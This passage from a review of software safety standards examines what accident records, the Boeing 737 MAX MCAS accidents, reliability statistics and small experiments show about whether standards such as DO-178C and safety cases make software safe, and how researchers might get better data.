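| Parts of the new EN 50126, another railway standard, risked being inconsistent | Delays to the standard and difficulty in showing conformance |
| People interpreted Safety Integrity Level 0 differently | Developers treated software that affected safety as if only quality were at stake |
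| A vendor made an uncontrolled change to a standard in development | Important parts of the change might escape discussion |
| ISO 26262-6 is ambiguous and incomplete | Verdicts on conformance might vary widely |

Only the train project involved a product that was declared conformant and then proved unfit for safe use. Even there, the lack of management guidance was just one of the causes. Non-disclosure agreements prevented Fusani and Lami from giving more detail, so outsiders cannot check how much of the trouble came from the standards.

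A direct test would give several assessors the same evidence and compare their verdicts. Graydon and Holloway suggest a simpler study, a survey to find out whether assessors interpret a standard's objectives identically. Measurements of either kind are rare. In a recent example from outside safety standards, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports how two assessors scored 30 instances of security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one point in 96.7%, which is not very demanding on a four-point scale. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalised large differences.

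The disagreements clustered where documents described a practice, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, but no separate artifact showed that the project enforced it. The difficulty is much like the one with IEC 61508's code reviews. But results from two people using a security rubric can't show how consistently assessors apply DO-178C.

Even agreement among assessors would not be enough, because they might all adopt a lenient reading, as the Common Methodology encourages them to do with the word "tested".

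### Whether regulators can judge arguments

Conformance arguments and goal-based standards both rely on assessors who can evaluate reasoning. Critics of goal-based standards say this asks too much of regulators, who would need some skill in logic and an understanding of any method a developer might choose. In *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, Holloway and Johnson (2014) wrote that this criticism seemed self-evidently right, but they wanted evidence before anyone relied on it.

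They proposed starting with a survey of aviation regulators in the United States and the European Union. It would cover their education, training and daily work, what they know about reasoning and argumentation, and where they feel unprepared. Small experiments would then test three hypotheses:

- Regulators know enough to assess whether a system complies with current standards.
- They do not know enough to evaluate the relative strengths of different arguments for the same conclusion.
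- They do not know enough to assess a safety argument that does not rely on compliance with current prescriptive standards.

Holloway and Johnson thought aviation regulators could almost certainly assess compliance. The inconsistencies that Hayhurst and colleagues found are still a reason to test this, since regulators may know the standard well but apply it differently from one another.

The proposal's main difficulty is finding participants. Holloway and Johnson thought it unlikely that any regulatory authority would join the survey, and far less likely that enough regulators would take part in the experiments to give statistically significant results. Other people could stand in for regulators only in comparing the strength of arguments. The researchers would also have to invent a system realistic enough to be a fair test but simple enough to have a right answer.

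Even a successful experiment would measure the competence of individuals, and Holloway and Johnson accept that the competence of the whole organisation matters more. Training would not remove every obstacle. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automated review, notes that most reviewers know a system less well than its developers do, and that a large assurance case can fill hundreds of pages.

### Whether safety cases work

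Safety cases are no better supported by evidence than prescriptive standards. Habli and colleagues judge the evidence for the value of safety cases to be weak, and warn that without something better the safety case community "risks a crisis of legitimacy". They describe published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Habli and Hawkins had both helped to propose conformance arguments, so the criticism comes from people who favour structured arguments. The main review of the effectiveness of safety cases, which Knight and two colleagues produced for NASA in 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews.

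Habli and colleagues would rather ask whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and where and how, than simply whether they work. They think the simpler question is unhelpful because a safety case almost certainly has some effect, if only because it uses money that could have paid for other safety work. In 2020, M. S. Graydon proposed hypotheses of the form that one kind of argument gives a particular person more of some benefit than an alternative does. Habli and colleagues object that these hypotheses leave out the type of system and the circumstances in which people build it. They want researchers to set out rival explanations, including unfavourable ones, of how safety cases change what engineers do, and find out which fits best.

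They sketch a study of airborne software that would compare a safety case in GSN, a log showing that every hazard's risk is low or tolerable, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use interviews, surveys and observation to see whether engineers understood and controlled the software's contribution to hazards. They would then count the safety events the software caused over five years. One hypothesis is that a clearer, more rigorous argument would make little difference for conventional wheel-braking software but would reduce such events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft.

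McDermid's objection that dangerous failures are too rare to measure would probably apply to the count of events. The questions about engineers' understanding look more practical, although better understanding is only an indirect sign of safety. Habli and colleagues admit that the whole study would be expensive and consider case studies of real projects more feasible.

Research on the subject has been slow to become more empirical. Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2014), in *An extended systematic literature review on provision of evidence for safety certification*, reviewed 218 studies and found that researchers had not validated a large majority of the proposed approaches in realistic settings. Ten years later, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) still found relatively few empirical studies. Researchers struggle to obtain complete assurance cases, so most of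 these studies, including this one of 19 practitioners, have used interviews or questionnaires. These methods can show what people believe about safety cases, but not whether they are right.

Several leading AI developers have begun to refer to safety cases, although *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes their suitability for general-purpose AI as contested. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that safety cases for AI alignment differ significantly from established practice, so even good evidence from aviation might not apply to AI.

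Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, names three weaknesses in current practice: confirmation bias, assurance work done after the fact, and safety cases that are only a paperwork exercise. To address them, he proposes changing how engineers develop safety cases so that they pay more attention to ways the system may be unsafe. Fusani and Lami saw similar late paperwork under prescriptive standards, so replacing those standards with goal-based ones would probably not eliminate it.

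## What accident records, reliability models and experiments show

Defenders of DO-178C usually point to how aircraft software has performed in service. Daniels wrote in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, yet nobody had blamed software failure for a hull loss (an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond repair) in passenger service. In 2012, Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety at MIT, wrote that approaches based on standards had "lowered accident rates dramatically" in some industries, such as aviation. John Rushby judged in 2011 that certification with DO-178B "does seem to be effective". He thought this was probably because its requirements were sound and people carried them out diligently, but perhaps also because of safety culture, experience and conservatism, which outsourcing might erode.

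### The argument from history

Graydon and Holloway find the argument that good accident records show that standards work unconvincing. Careful developers might both conform to a standard and build safe software, so their care could explain the record. Nobody has measured the correlation between conformance and safety, and it would be hard to measure because many applications have not been used enough to show how often very rare events occur, developers have used several editions of the standards, and some assessors may have been lenient. Even if a standard worked well for past systems, it might work less well for new ones with more complex processors, more networking or more autonomy.

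A count of hull losses also leaves out failures that pilots survived. In 2005, a failed air data unit upset a Boeing 777 in flight near Perth, but the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that aviation has relied less on automation than people suppose, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when it fails. Peter Ladkin, a safety consultant in Bielefeld, adds two Qantas A330 incidents from 2008. In *Correctness by Construction* (2020), he argues that incorrectly implemented software could well have caused three hull losses, and that luck and piloting skill prevented them.

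Defects are much more common than accidents, so records of defects could be more informative, but few are public. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) describes the results of static analysis, which examines code without running it, on software for British military aircraft. The programs had between 3,000 and 300,000 lines and controlled systems such as engines, flight surfaces and anti-skid brakes. The analysts found no significant difference in anomaly rates between software at DO-178B Level A, which requires tests that achieve MC/DC, and Level B, which does not. Programming language seemed to matter much more. On average, they found one anomaly per 6 to 38 lines of C, per 40 lines of Ada, and per 250 lines of SPARK, a version of Ada designed for high-integrity software.

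This finding counts somewhat against the view that Level A software must have fewer defects, but it is far from conclusive. German doesn't give the two rates or the number of programs at each level, and only about 1% of all the anomalies had safety implications. Static analysis also finds anomalies that even extensive tests miss, so the comparison may not reveal a difference in the faults that tests do catch. Daniels cites the finding as one about the Lockheed C-130J, but German's article covers a wider range of aircraft software.

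### The 737 MAX accidents

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Daniels (2020) reports in *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* that both aircraft were less than four months old.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was the software central to both accidents. The aircraft had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, and tended to pitch up when its angle of attack, the angle at which it met the oncoming air, was high. MCAS countered this by adjusting the tail to push the nose down. Hampton and Daniels (2021), in *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?*, explain that it used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. When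 the pilots pulled it back up, the reading was still wrong, so MCAS activated again, and Boeing had never tested repeated activation.

The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software did what its requirements specified. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) blame those requirements, which led to full nose-down trim after a sensor failure. They see the same pattern in earlier accidents. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, its ground spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because the software required both main landing gear struts to register weight.

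Daniels and Tudor therefore make a narrower claim than Daniels did in 2014. They say that nobody has attributed a hull loss in passenger service to software developed to DO-178B failing to implement its requirements correctly. If the purpose of DO-178B is to ensure that software meets its requirements, the 737 MAX accidents are not direct evidence against it. However, 346 people died in aircraft whose MCAS software met its requirements, which shows that correct software in this sense does not guarantee safety.

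Even the narrower claim needs a qualification, because some software on the 737 MAX, though not the software that pushed the nose down, did not work as intended. The aircraft was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. The supplier had introduced this dependency by mistake while fixing another problem, and Boeing's tests of the fix did not detect it. Hampton and Daniels report that more than 80% of the fleet had the defect, and they list the missing alert among the reasons the Lion Air crew in the first accident was poorly equipped to diagnose the problem.

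The software level was also questionable. Ladkin quotes the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General on how Boeing chose it. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an unintended activation in four seconds, which made the event Hazardous. A reaction time of more than ten seconds would have made it Catastrophic. Boeing then reduced the classification to Major, which put MCAS at Level C, by applying a "statistical credit" on the grounds that a typical flight was unlikely to be outside normal conditions. Yet a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to react in 2012. In a mailing-list discussion, Daniels (2020) called Boeing's reasons very poor and said the FAA deserved criticism for accepting them.

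Following DO-178C at a higher level would not necessarily have exposed the flaw, because developers would have collected more evidence that the code met the same unsafe requirements. Daniels and Ladkin agree that more software testing would not have found it. The classification mainly affected the system's design. Ladkin argues that without the statistical credit, Boeing would have had to provide a backup for the sensor. The failure was in the separate safety process that DO-178C relies on. A study of DO-178C alone would miss such a failure, which supports Graydon and Holloway's suggestion that researchers examine how combinations of standards affect safety.

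### Why testing cannot settle the question

Regulators could avoid relying on a standard if testing could show directly that software was reliable enough. For the most critical systems, it cannot.

If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that a program with that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing, so λt must equal ln 20, or about 3. If λ is one failure per billion hours, the test must last about 3 billion hours without a failure. Daniels and Tudor cite the same figure from IEC 61508-7, along with 4.6 billion hours for 99% confidence.

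One computer would take about 342,000 years to run for 3 billion hours. Even if all 27,012 commercial jets that Daniels and Tudor count had run identical software day and night, they would have needed almost 13 years to reach that total. Engineers must also restart the test if they observe a failure or change the software, unless they can justify keeping the earlier data.

Testing can show that software meets less demanding reliability targets. The main protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, because the plant had other protections. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that engineers eventually showed through statistical testing that the system met this target. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) calculates that 4.61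 million successful tests can support 99% confidence in a failure probability of no more than one in a million. Ashmore's test environment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer could finish in under eight minutes. But the tests must represent real use, and engineers need an automatic way to check the results. For software that runs continuously, the equivalent is 4.61 million hours of successful testing.

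Ashmore thinks even a rough estimate of software reliability is useful. Suppose a system fails if a single mechanical part fails, with probability 1 in 100,000, or if software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails once in 100 times. If engineers treat the software as practically perfect, they will concentrate on the single part. If they can justify only a 1 in 100 failure probability for the software, the risk that it and its backup both fail is 1 in 10,000, assuming the failures are independent, and they should concentrate on those two instead. A standard that gives no estimate of reliability can therefore lead engineers to spend money on the wrong component.

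### Confidence that software has no faults

Rushby and colleagues offer another way to connect a standard with reliability. They propose that assurance gives people confidence that software has no faults at all, or at least none that could cause failures of the severity in question. The probability of surviving n independent flights without a failure is then:

P(survive n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

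Here p is the probability that the software is fault-free, and q is the probability that it fails on any one flight if it has a fault. Fault-free software never fails, so the result can't fall below p, however many flights there are. In the table, p is 0.99 and q is 1 in 10,000, a value chosen for illustration.

| Number of flights | Chance of no failure if p is 0.99 | Chance of no failure if the software certainly has a fault |
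|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 99.0% | 0.005% |

Regulators also want protection in case the software has a fault. Rushby and colleagues calculate that if p is above 0.9, the chance of survival stays well above p even under the worst assumption about q, as long as more than a tenth of the n flights have already passed without failure. However, an aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, and flight tests provide only about 1,000.

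Their solution is for regulators to start with only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If nothing fails, those passenger flights become part of the evidence that a larger fleet will be safe for the next six months, and so on. Rushby and colleagues consider this the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in industries such as commercial aviation.

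The model depends heavily on p. Testing cannot supply all the confidence. Ladkin (2005) explains that anyone who wants to show by testing that software fails less than once in a million hours must already be about that confident before testing. In the model, this prior confidence comes from conformance, so someone has to find out how much confidence conformance justifies.

Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that have met all seven objectives in one section of DO-178C, and to estimate how many might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. But their answers would mostly reflect their faith in the standard. Researchers could instead count systems that had never failed this way. They would need a random sample of about 300 systems with no faults to be 95% confident that at least 99% of systems were fault-free, and a system that has never failed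 may still contain a fault. Rushby and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in both approaches. They also planned to show certifiers the model and ask whether they found it plausible.

### The dispute over software statistics

Daniels and Tudor reject much of this kind of reasoning. Many reliability models represent software as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure, but Daniels and Tudor argue that software rarely behaves this way. A program might work correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run because a counter overflows. Another might run for four years, or 35,040 hours, and then fail on 29 February. DO-178C also warns against using software levels to assign failure rates.

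Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the model's stated conditions. If each trial starts with the memory reset, no old counter value can affect the result. If the date affects the software, tests that never included a leap day did not cover the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini call the second case a textbook mistake and point out that more general models cover situations where the probability of failure changes.

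The mathematics in the replies is convincing, but engineers still have to know which conditions matter. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change from Ariane 4's operating conditions had a catastrophic effect on the software. The assumptions are easier to defend for a reactor protection system, which may go a year between demands, than for software that runs throughout every flight in changing conditions.

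Littlewood and Strigini make their best point in reply to Daniels and Tudor, who say that nearly 30 years of service show that meeting the objectives of DO-178C or DO-178B has been sufficient for aircraft certification. Littlewood and Strigini say this is also a statistical argument, but a vague one. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems had achieved the target of one failure in a billion hours, and that they had done so because of the standard. They could then estimate the chance that the next aircraft type would also succeed. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the flight record is extraordinarily impressive, but they expect that such an estimate would still leave too high a probability of catastrophic failure over an aircraft type's lifetime without further evidence from testing and operation.

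### Experiments on parts of a standard

Researchers who cannot experiment on a whole standard can test its requirements one at a time and infer the standard's value from the results. Graydon and Holloway call this assessment by parts. It can show causation because the researcher controls the conditions, but a technique's value may depend on which other techniques developers use with it.

In an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, different people wrote versions of a program from the same requirements. According to Daniels and Tudor, each version was extremely reliable, but more than one version failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. Multiplying the versions' failure rates would therefore have overestimated the benefit of using several together. A later analysis of the same data found that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine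 times more reliable than a single version. Reviews and tests might also miss the same faults, so a researcher who measured them separately could not tell how well they worked together.

Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, designed an experiment on one common practice. Case studies show that engineers find errors when they rewrite informal requirements in a more formal notation. Habli and Rae list five possible reasons:

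- The new notation is more precise.
- Rewriting requirements in any form reveals errors.
- The people who use formal methods are experts.
- They spend more time on the requirements.
- Their tools automate some of the checking.

Participants would rewrite a set of requirements and report the problems they found. The researchers would vary all five factors to see which independently increased the number of problems found. The answer could affect cost. If extra time explained most of the benefit, for example, a standard might get the same result by requiring longer reviews.

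The experiment could easily become too large, since just two settings for each factor would give 32 combinations. A factor that helps in small amounts but not in large ones would also be hard to detect. Habli and Rae did not yet know how many participants they needed or how long the task should take. They proposed starting with students and recruiting a supporter of each explanation to agree in advance that the test was fair.

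Daniels proposed comparing whole levels of DO-178B. One team would verify an existing open-source program, such as OpenSSL, to Level D. A second team would verify it to Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A. The researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent. The comparison would show what Levels B and A each added, but any difference between Levels D and C might be due to the different teams. The experiment would also test only verification, since the program was not developed under DO-178B. In 2022, Daniels and Tudor still based their case for the standard on service experience, not on results from an experiment like this.

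The completed experiments are smaller. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students into three groups. The students used three safety analysis methods on train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Two of the methods were long established. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to its possible causes, and failure modes and effects analysis works forward from the failure of each component. The third, STPA, is newer and looks for unsafe control actions, including those that occur when no component has failed.

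Students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA but took longer. They did not find any method significantly easier to use or understand. The result is relevant to accidents like those of the 737 MAX, where the requirements were at fault. But identifying more requirements does not necessarily make a system safer, and experienced engineers might perform differently.

Daniels and Tudor describe a blind trial in which researchers put 48 errors into the requirements and designs of six automotive functions. Three people checked the requirements and designs, one by review, one with a commercial tool and one with a formal-methods tool called Modelworks. All three found all 48 errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which method catches more. The person using Modelworks also found an error that nobody had planted, and worked 60–80% faster. Tudor's company makes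 Modelworks, and because only one person used each method, the speed gap might be partly due to differences between the people.

There is less evidence on the techniques that standards specifically require. Experts disagree about the value of MC/DC, and Graydon and Holloway found little public data on it. They cite earlier research, including NASA's Guidance and Control Software project and a study of the MISRA C coding rules, but report that definitive evidence is rarely available for techniques that standards require or recommend.

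### Access to data and participants

Better studies need cooperation from companies. Even if firms released their defect records, the numbers might not be comparable, because one firm may record every defect and another only those it finds after unit testing. Graydon and Holloway suggest that researchers specify the data they need and companies state the conditions under which they would share it. A trusted intermediary could then combine and anonymise the records. Daniels doubted that industry would release the service history of DO-178B software, or even that such data existed.

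It is similarly hard to find suitable participants for experiments. Students are easy to recruit but may not represent professional engineers, and few professionals would volunteer enough time to build a full-scale safety argument. Graydon and Holloway propose that companies let employees join studies during working hours, much as professionals already donate time to review technical papers. A central website or mailing list could match volunteers with researchers.
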